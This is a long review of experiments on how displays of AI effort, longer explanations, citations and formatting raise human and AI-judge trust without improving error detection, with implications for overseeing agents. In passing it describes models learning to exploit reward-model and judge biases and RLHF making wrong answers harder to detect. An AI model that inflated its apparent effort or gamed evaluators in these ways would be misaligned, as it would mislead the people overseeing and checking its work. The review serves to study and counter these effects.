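Many chatbots now display a short passage of "thinking" before they answer. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a bad habit and with a difficult feeling. Two groups saw a panel for five seconds before the advice arrived. One group read that the chatbot aimed to be supportive and empathetic, and the other read that it would give expert guidance based on reliable knowledge. A third group saw no panel. The model received the same instructions for writing the advice in all three groups.

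The group that saw the panel promising expertise gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for "understanding and trust", compared with 61.7 in the group without a panel. Three of the four questions behind that score are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and only one is about trust. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly. The panel came with a five-second pause, and no group had the pause without the text, so the wait may account for some of the difference.

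Some participants took the panel as evidence about the advice. One wrote that it "affirmed" that the information came from what the chatbot considered reliable sources, though the panel showed only what the chatbot intended to do. Another expected a strategic, personalized response, received a basic one, and was disappointed "because the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

Visible effort can backfire when the result looks thin. This gives users some protection against an agent that works for an hour and returns two vague sentences, but not against one that returns a long, detailed and wrong report, because that report looks like what an hour of work should produce.

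### The discount for AI work

People often value work less when they believe an AI made it. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to evaluate slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some read that a human professional had written them and others that an AI system had. Those who saw the AI label rated the slogans lower and had less trust in the author's ability to write good ones.

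Low perceived effort is probably part of the explanation. Rix and colleagues (2025), whom Chen and colleagues cite, trace some of the discount on AI-made products to beliefs about the love and effort that went into them. But Nikolova and colleagues connect their result on trust to a broader aversion to algorithms, which can have other causes.

People who saw the AI label were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to contribute a slogan of their own, a drop of about 13%, mainly because of the Dutch participants. If reviewers react the same way, they might put less effort into checking an agent's work, however much of it there is. But writing a slogan is very different from checking one, and Nikolova and colleagues note that Abel and Johnson (2025) found that people put more effort into a later reading task after seeing an AI label.

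An AI label may lower people's initial opinion of a piece of work, but a display of activity may then raise it. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, one person who saw no panel complained that the AI had "put minimal effort into its response". Such complaints give developers a reason to show more activity, whether or not their products do more work.

### Agents that work for minutes or hours

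Watching a search for 30 seconds is a poor model of using an agent that runs all afternoon, because the user will probably do something else in the meantime and see only a summary at the end. A note that the agent worked for three hours resembles Kruger and colleagues' poem experiment, which did not replicate well. A dashboard that lists several agents with their session lengths is closer to the experiment with two paintings, so it seems more likely to mislead.

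Users can see from a live log that an agent has not stalled, which is useful regardless of the quality of its work. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), eight participants had trouble following an AI agent's ongoing work, including whether it was still running. One asked for live logs "to get a feeling something is actually happening". Another was encouraged by speed, choosing to wait because the agent had done well "so fast". But users may also take a live log as a sign of progress. The labor illusion experiments suggest that a list of 40 searches could impress them even if the searches found nothing.

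That risk should be greatest for tasks whose results the user cannot easily judge, like the minimum wage estimate, because effort swayed people most when the armor's quality was hard to judge.

Morales found that consumers stopped rewarding effort once they thought it was meant to win them over, so users might give less credit to a busy display if they were told that its designers chose it to make the product feel thorough. The disclosure test that Chen and colleagues propose could be adapted to agents by telling half the users that the number of steps on the screen does not indicate the quality of the result.

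## Experiments on longer explanations

AI systems usually give reasons with their answers, and developers can adjust how many. Unlike a longer wait or a busier display, extra reasons can contain information that helps the reader judge the answer, so a reader who becomes more confident after a longer explanation may be right to do so. To find out, researchers have to measure discrimination (how well readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones) as well as confidence.

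### Three lengths of explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both. They showed people in the United States a question and a language model's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, ranging from high school to professional exam level, and others were trivia. The researchers chose questions on which the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

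In the experiment on length, 179 people judged 40 answers each. Each answer had nine explanations, one for every combination of three lengths and three levels of stated certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Nobody saw the same question twice. The answer was the same in all nine versions, so the extra words could not make it more accurate.

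People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after the nine-word version, which contained no explanation. Only the first comparison is therefore purely about length. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors of 25 for long against short and over 100 for short against nine words. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, so it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

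To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for one who always ranks right answers above wrong ones. The AUC averaged 0.54 with the hundred-word explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, which gave no reasons. The Bayes factor of 0.23 favors no real difference in how well readers spotted errors.

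The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than people did after reading the models' default explanations. The AUC was about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' probabilities and about 0.6 for the readers. Steyvers calls this difference a "discrimination gap" in a UC Irvine (2025) statement on the study. The gap narrowed when the researchers kept only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. Readers can therefore use a plain statement of doubt, provided the model includes it when its internal probability is low.

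### Higher confidence without better discrimination

Suppose an overseer reads six answers from an agent, three right and three wrong, each with a short explanation. Another overseer with the same habits reads the same answers with long explanations, which raise their confidence in each answer by 20 points.

| Answer | Confidence after short explanation | Confidence after long explanation |
|---|---|---|
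| A (right) | 40% | 60% |
| B (right) | 50% | 70% |
| C (right) | 65% | 85% |
| D (wrong) | 30% | 50% |
| E (wrong) | 45% | 65% |
| F (wrong) | 70% | 90% |

There are nine ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them (A over D, B over D and E, C over D and E), so the AUC is 5/9, or 0.56, in both columns. But average confidence rises from 50%, which matches the share of right answers, to 70%.

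If both overseers accept any answer they consider at least 60% likely to be right, the first accepts C and F, one of which is wrong. The second accepts all but D, and two of those answers are wrong. The long explanations have doubled the number of wrong answers accepted and tripled the number of right ones.

The second overseer could undo this by raising the threshold to 80%, but only if they knew how much confidence the extra text had added. The extra confidence would also do no harm if each overseer checked the three answers they trusted least, since those are A, D and E in both columns. It matters more when a manager compares two equally accurate agents whose reports differ in length, because the manager would trust the wordier one 20 points more.

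### Brief and extensive reasoning

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) measured trust by whether people followed the AI's advice. In the preregistered experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For each candidate, they saw ratings for education and experience, made a decision, read the AI's recommendation and decided again. After 20 candidates, they also began to see a rating for personality fit. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating, which had the largest weight in the formula for who should be hired.

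One group saw a note that the AI was thinking, then the recommendation without any reasoning. A second group read one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation. A third group read that line of reasoning and two others that led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the extra rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
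| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

With the extra rating, agreement rose by 4 percentage points when people saw brief reasoning and by only another 0.4 when they saw extensive reasoning. The presence of reasoning seems to have mattered more than its length. Effort cues alone cannot explain the increase, since the group without reasoning also knew the AI was "thinking".

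The last row shows the researchers' measure of how well people used their private knowledge. People who saw no reasoning gained 18.2 points in accuracy once they had the personality rating, while those who saw extensive reasoning gained 15.0. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that seeing the reasoning made people use less of their private knowledge, which lowered their gain by about 3 points. But the measure may overstate this loss. Before people had the personality rating, the AI was more accurate than they were, and those who saw its reasoning did slightly better because they followed it more often. They started from a higher base, which would shrink their gain from the rating even if they used it just as well.

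Overseers of AI agents often have private knowledge of this kind. For example, a manager may know that a supplier is about to close when the agent recommending it does not. This experiment suggests that reading the agent's reasons makes the manager a little less likely to overrule it, even when the manager knows what the agent is missing.

### Explanations compared with none

Most other experiments compare an explanation with none, or change several things along with the length. They still help show whether more text improves people's judgment.

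In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their accuracy only rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or two more correct predictions per hundred. Some explanations misled people. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive but uninformative explanation.

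The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice or a second look may account for some of the added confidence. The volunteers were also predicting what the model would say, not judging whether it was right. Still, the contrast is striking, and it agrees with the result on long explanations.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten problems in the style of a law school entrance test with help from an AI that got half of them right. Some saw only the AI's answers, some also saw a summary of its reasoning, and some had to read the full reasoning before they could reveal the answer. Trust was 3.61 out of 5 with answers only, 3.83 with summaries and 3.80 with full reasoning. People solved an average of 6.2 problems with answers only, 6.1 with summaries and 5.5 with full reasoning, but each group believed they had solved about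 eight.

People's confidence in their answers barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in any group, with an AUC between 0.56 and 0.59. The cleaner comparison is between the group that saw summaries and the group that saw only answers, because GPT-5 produced both. The full reasoning came from a different model, and people had to press a button to see its answer, so length may not be why the full-reasoning group solved fewer problems.

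For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates because they could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem. Each participant got eight questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answer was wrong on half of the questions. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers that each group accepted, with the second column calculated from the reported accuracy.

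| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", and say they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. In their data, however, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, so readers may have learned something from it. With 25 people per group, differences of a few points could easily be chance. Giving arguments both for and against was the only format that clearly lowered the share of wrong answers accepted while raising the share of right ones.

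The full reasoning also persuaded people more than its summary did, whereas in the hiring experiment a longer version added almost nothing. But a summary leaves out steps that a reader could test, while the longer version in the hiring experiment only added more routes to the same recommendation.

### When the evidence is one click away

Explanations did not raise confidence in an experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*. The experiment also forms a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The researchers asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. People could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research, and they could click to open the two documents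 behind each verdict.

One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation, just one sentence that restated the verdict and a certainty percentage. The groups did not differ detectably in confidence, trust or use of the AI's verdicts. People followed 36% of the wrong verdicts with no explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty.

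People did check less when they had explanations. In the group without them, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 57% and 55% in the other two groups. People seem to have read the explanations in place of some of the documents. This did little harm in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarized the documents and people could still open a document when something looked odd. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

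An agent's work report could have the same effect with worse consequences. If the report misstates what is in the files, a reader who relies on it instead of the files will miss the error. The experiment does not show how often that would happen, because its explanations drew on documents the participants had in front of them.

### Factual claims and persuasion

The largest body of evidence on how much an AI says comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 19 language models and 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The models tried to persuade people of a position on one of 707 issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. People rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

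The researchers randomly assigned each model a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values or providing facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions.

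When models made more claims, a larger share of them were also false. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other strategies. With the instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% without it. In the conditions that the researchers predicted to be most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or roughly seven, were inaccurate. The average across conditions was 6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or roughly one, were inaccurate.

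People apparently responded to how many factual claims they heard, and gave false ones about as much weight as true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

The researchers randomized the strategy rather than the number of claims, so other features of a fact-heavy conversation may have helped persuade people. A political opinion also has no correct answer, so a shift of 10 points is not in itself an error. But the result is a reason for caution about long work reports, because an agent told to justify its recommendation thoroughly may produce more findings, get more of them wrong and still be more convincing.

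Detail can sway people on factual questions too. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied detail and tone separately in a preregistered experiment with 304 people. The detailed answers had more facts, statistics and citations. People changed their beliefs most after detailed answers in a moderately confident tone. Very confident answers also strengthened or weakened people's beliefs, but were less likely to reverse them.

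In another experiment, *Trust Me on This* (2026), people saw two answers to the same question and chose the one they trusted more. Many chose the objectively worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Detail was only one of these factors, and a much larger literature covers raters' general preference for long answers.

### Why the results differ

In a psychology study cited by Chen, Gao and Liang, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) found that giving more arguments made people easier to persuade when they had little at stake in an issue, whereas people whom the issue affected paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. On this account, readers who have no reason to think hard use the number of arguments as a shortcut.

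Chen, Gao and Liang see their result as contradicting the persuasion literature, since extensive reasoning was no more convincing than brief reasoning. But the two may be compatible. Their participants had already made a decision of their own and earned money for being right, though the stake was only 7.5 cents, so they had some reason to weigh the reasoning instead of counting its parts.

How researchers measure trust also matters. Steyvers and colleagues asked for a probability, which shows a small increase in confidence. In the hiring experiment, people could only agree or disagree with the AI's recommendation. Someone whose confidence rises from 70% to 80% agrees either way, so a longer explanation could have raised confidence without changing the result. Agreement was also close to 90% before the extra rating appeared, which left little room for it to rise.

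Few of the experiments change only length. A longer explanation usually contains more facts, more hedges or more steps, and any of these could affect the reader. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on warm and personally tailored chatbots, measured the length of the answers after the fact and found that it did not predict how much they persuaded people. But tailoring also changed the length, so that analysis cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of tailoring. A stricter test would pad an explanation with sentences that add no information and compare its effect on readers with that of the original.

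For people who oversee agents, the most important difference between the experiments is probably the reader's ability to check the model's answer. Participants in the experiment on three lengths had little besides the explanation to judge by. On multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. The fact-checkers had the documents on the same screen, and the explanations did not affect their confidence. The experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

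In one experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers who were familiar with a problem got the most help from the AI's reasoning or its summary, while those who were not confident that they could solve it did best with arguments for and against. An overseer who could do the agent's task may therefore benefit more from a long account of its reasoning than someone who delegates the task because they cannot do it themselves.

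## Length preference in human raters, reward models and AI judges

*Length bias* is a rater's preference for longer output beyond what its content justifies. A reader who takes length as a sign of quality may accept a few wrong answers. Raters with this bias can affect many more answers, because developers train language models on their ratings, and a model can learn from them to write more than the user needs.

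### How a rater's preference becomes a model's habit

To collect ratings, a developer shows a person two answers to the same question, usually without saying which model wrote them, and asks which is better. Many developers also use an *AI judge*, a language model that picks the better answer, because it costs far less than a person.

The developer then uses these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a single score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

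1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

Training a model to maximize a reward model's score can turn raters' slight preference for longer answers into a strong tendency to produce them. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. By the formula, the reward model will score the longer one 0.2 points higher. A developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will then keep the longer one every time. Real training is less extreme, because other things also affect the score and developers usually limit how far a model can move from its starting point, but it repeats the same small push over a great many answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise warns that when an AI judge supplies the reward, models may learn to exploit its biases instead of writing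 better answers.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that longer answers accounted for a large part of the reward that models gained in training. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Chiang and Lee (2024) that used GPT-4 as a stand-in for a reward model on questions that needed no calculation. GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers full of unnecessary arithmetic, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one right.

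Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training models on human approval made the models' wrong answers harder for people to spot. The result is not specifically about length, but it shows that training on approval can make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Correcting a ranking for length

Rankings of language models have a similar weakness, since a developer could move a model up by making its answers longer. Two well-known rankings offer versions that correct for length. AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model, has a length-controlled version designed by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024). Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, calls its version *style control* because it also corrects for formatting.

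The correction starts with a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to the votes. In its simplest form, the equation is

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + b × (length difference).

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing, so zero means an even chance. The analyst estimates the models' strengths and b together from all the votes. This works because model A writes the longer answer to some questions and the shorter one to others, so the analyst can see how often A wins at different lengths. The analyst then sets the length term to zero and recalculates how often A would win.

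In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated b at 0.334 from about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. They normalized the length differences, so b applies to one unit on a common scale. The table uses their b for two invented models, A and B, where A is slightly stronger (by 0.07).

| A's answer is | Log-odds that A wins | Share of votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| one unit longer | 0.07 + 0.334 = 0.404 | 60% |
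| equally long | 0.07 | 52% |
| one unit shorter | 0.07 − 0.334 = −0.264 | 43% |

If A's answers are usually one unit longer, A wins about 60% of the votes and looks clearly better. Setting the length term to zero reduces A's share to 52%, so most of its lead came from length.

According to Borisov and colleagues, the correction made AlpacaEval's ranking harder to manipulate with long answers and brought it closer to Chatbot Arena's. But the regression doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If A's longer answers won because they covered something the user needed, the correction removes credit for that too. It also changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains a model on the original votes will still teach it any length bias they contain.

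### Votes for citations

An agent that searches the web can also look thorough by listing many sources. Miroyan and colleagues ran a version of Chatbot Arena for search-based chatbots in the spring of 2025. Its 11,650 users, from 136 countries, asked their own questions and voted for one of two anonymous answers.

Answers with more citations tended to win (a coefficient of 0.209). The researchers had a language model check whether the cited pages in about 800 conversations supported the claims they were attached to. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. By the formula above, one extra unit of either would give an answer about 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal rival.

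Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked, and the language model may have misjudged some of the pages. Models that reason before they answer generally won more votes than comparable models that do not, even though they cited fewer sources.

The pattern fits a 2024 experiment by Guiming Chen and colleagues, cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and AI judges. A list of 30 sources is therefore weak evidence of a research agent's competence until the person overseeing the agent has opened a few of them.

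### Do AI judges still prefer longer answers?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about length preference. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on padded answers. A language model answered 50 questions in an average of 64 words each, then expanded the answers to an average of 178 words without adding facts. A fair judge should call each pair of short and long answers a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so a judge that chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs and the shorter one in 30% would score +0.40.

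Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a standard collection that includes human votes. The correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The 21 include all five of Soumik's judges, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement.

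| Judge | Bias score on padded pairs (Soumik) | Correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two measures rank the judges differently. Claude Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference for short answers on the padded pairs but also the highest correlation of the five judges on MT-Bench, although that correlation, 0.0035, is close to zero.

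This is probably because padded pairs are meant to differ only in length, while MT-Bench pairs also differ in quality, which can hide a length bias. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, 20 are equally good, and the longer answer is better in 36 and worse in 44. A judge that always recognizes the better answer, but picks the longer one in 70% of ties, would choose the longer answer 50 times (36 + 14). It would look neutral, although it would score +0.40 on padded pairs. An equally accurate judge with no length bias would choose the longer answer only 46 times. Nothing shows that MT-Bench has this mix, but a correlation near zero does not rule it out.

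Both tests have other weaknesses. Soumik's used only 50 pairs, and in 16 of them the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. The scores are based on actual length, but those pairs are not padded as intended. Claude's score of −0.12 reflects a net difference of six verdicts. It rose to +0.06 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, and to +0.14 when the prompt also included a scoring rubric and the judge saw each pair in both orders. The same changes moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26 and +0.28. One line of the paper says that all the judges prefer shorter answers, but its own table contradicts this.

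Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and switched off or limited built-in reasoning in models that have it. This may matter because asking for analysis increased the preference for length in two of Soumik's judges. Norman and colleagues recommend giving length bias less emphasis in standard pairwise tests, but caution that their result does not mean the problem is solved.

The padded pairs are more relevant to a principal who worries about padding, because they show that some widely used judges favored extra words that added no facts. They don't show how often this preference changes the verdict between two ordinary answers. A company that relies on an AI judge would have to test that with its own prompt.

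The kind of padding seems to matter too. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) padded answers by repeating some of the sentences already in them. Even a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, chose the padded version in only 3 of 40 English judgments, though it did so in 10 of 40 in Hindi. Repetition is easy to notice, whereas Soumik's padding read like real elaboration, and language models are good at producing plausible padding. The two tests used different judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

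Formatting swayed four of Soumik's five AI judges more than length did. When comparing plain prose with the same content presented using headings, lists and bold type, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias score of +0.76 in favor of the formatted version, and Claude Sonnet 4 had +0.68. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. AI judges may therefore favor a well-formatted report more than a long one.

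### When the longer answer is better

Longer answers are often better. Soumik also took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut them off at about 40% of their length. The judges correctly preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of the pairs.

A judge that always picked the longer answer would do equally well on that test, so the test needs the padded pairs as a control. Claude Sonnet 4 is the most informative case. With the basic prompt, it chose the complete answer all 25 times but leaned slightly toward the shorter answer when the extra text was padding. Llama 3.3 70B favored the longer answer in both tests, so its 88% is weaker evidence that it can recognize a complete answer.

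Human voters also seem to have a reason for preferring longer answers. On Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact, less than half the overall figure. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Borisov and colleagues, argue that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. That makes the preference more reasonable, but raters may not know whether the information is true, a problem that also arose in the persuasion experiments.

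*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests AI judges on questions about images. It measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the right answer is the longer one minus its accuracy when the right answer is the shorter one. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a bias of 20 points. This measure counts actual errors instead of treating every vote for a long answer as a mistake, so it comes closer than the other two measures to what an overseer needs to know.

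### Reward models with concise and verbose answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for length bias. They had a language model write three answers to each of a large set of grade school math problems, including a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a verbose version of the correct answer of about 477 words. They checked how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, which should not depend on length.

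The researchers also tried to correct for length. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, then calculates a score from that list. They averaged the lists for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. Removing the component along that direction from every list before calculating the score should remove much of length's influence.

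| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins, before → after | Verbose correct answer wins, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, clearly shows how volume can be mistaken for competence. Before the correction, it scored 84% when the right answer was long but did no better than chance when the answers were about the same length, so it would presumably have preferred a long wrong answer too. After the correction, it did no better than chance in either case.

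The four newer models are biased against long answers. Their developers chose training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. The AllenAI model scored a wrong answer above the right one 19% of the time when the right answer was concise, and 44% of the time when the right answer was verbose. A fairly small language model wrote the verbose versions, so some may have been worse explanations, but they still reached the correct result. A principal who treats long reports as a bad sign could make the same mistake.

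The correction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models and had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B. It raised average accuracy only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each math problem.

A simpler remedy is to subtract points for length during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth (2026) found that this penalty shortened a model's answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training still pushed the model to raise its reward score, but through something other than length. Lamparth also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can give identical results whether a correction has worked, gone too far or shifted the problem elsewhere. To tell these outcomes apart, developers would have to examine what the model writes after training.

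### How much models overwrite

Borisov and colleagues built YapBench, a benchmark that measures how much needless text chatbots produce. Its 304 prompts need only a very short reply, and include factual questions, requests for one-line commands, and messages too vague to act on. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer and counted how many more characters a model's reply used. For example, the shortest sufficient answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". A 147-character reply that also gives the Fahrenheit figure and a note on air pressure is 146 characters too long.

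The test covered 76 models available around the end of 2025. The overall index averages the median excess length in the three categories and ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 87, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 540. Some of the strangest excess came in replies to vague messages. When the message was only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows, baseball and Spider-Man.

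The benchmark shows that many models write far more than a simple request needs, but it does not show that biased raters caused this. Developers may want a chatbot to explain its answers, and a beginner who asks for a command may welcome the explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also trained on human ratings, yet it is the least wordy model in the benchmark. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation between release date and the benchmark's index was 0.21 among 57 models, so release date explains little of the difference in length. More capable models were not consistently briefer or wordier, which is a reason not to judge a model's competence by the length of its replies.

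### From single answers to agent traces

Almost all of this evidence concerns single answers of a few hundred words. It applies most directly to an agent's work report, which is also prose that a person or an AI judge reads and rates. It applies less directly to a trace, which can run to thousands of lines and where an extra step may be a useful test, a repeated search or a sign that the agent is stuck.

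KC has designed a test for this that makes a worse copy of a correct trace, for example by swapping a tool, dropping a step or repeating steps unnecessarily. A judge that prefers the copy with the repeated steps has what KC calls trajectory-length bias. But KC has so far reported results only for ordinary text, from one small judge. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles in which AI judges read whole reasoning traces. The paper lists a preference for longer traces as a possible bias but does not correct for it.

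The closest result is evidence against a preference for length. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) had an AI judge compare 600 pairs of reasoning traces, around 10,000 characters each, from a newly trained model and a baseline. The longer trace won less than half the time. When both models had reached the right answer, the new model's trace won 82.7% of the comparisons in which it was much shorter and 20.0% of those in which it was much longer. The researchers suggest that a much longer trace often meant the model's reasoning had wandered.

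These records contained only a model's reasoning, with no tool calls or outside results. A judge might treat logs of searches differently. Wandering reasoning reads badly, while a neat list of fruitless searches might still look diligent. A judge can also follow an argument from the text alone, but often cannot tell from a log whether a search was worth making.

A stricter test for agents would pair short traces of successful runs with padded traces of failed ones, and padded traces of successful runs with short traces of failed ones. Researchers could then compare how often a judge picks the successful run in each kind of pair, and have people judge the same pairs under a realistic time limit.

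## Experiments in which people check automated work

Unlike a rater, who only has to say which of two answers is better, an overseer usually has to decide whether a single result is wrong, often with other work waiting. Psychologists studied this situation long before language models existed, first with aircraft automation and later with medical software. Their experiments suggest that a large volume of activity could weaken checking by making it slower and harder, even if the activity doesn't impress the overseer.

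### Monitoring a machine while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

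For some people, the routine's detection rate stayed the same, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures, which Parasuraman and colleagues call *complacency*. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the detection rate varied.

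Nothing in this experiment made the routine look hard-working. People missed its failures because they were busy with other tasks and saw nothing in its behavior that made them check again. Some of the steady routines had a low detection rate, so people seem able to become complacent without having a high opinion of the machine.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency and automation bias, and treats them as overlapping problems in which attention plays a central role. They conclude that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, so telling an overseer to be careful or adding a second one is not an obvious remedy.

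### Following wrong advice

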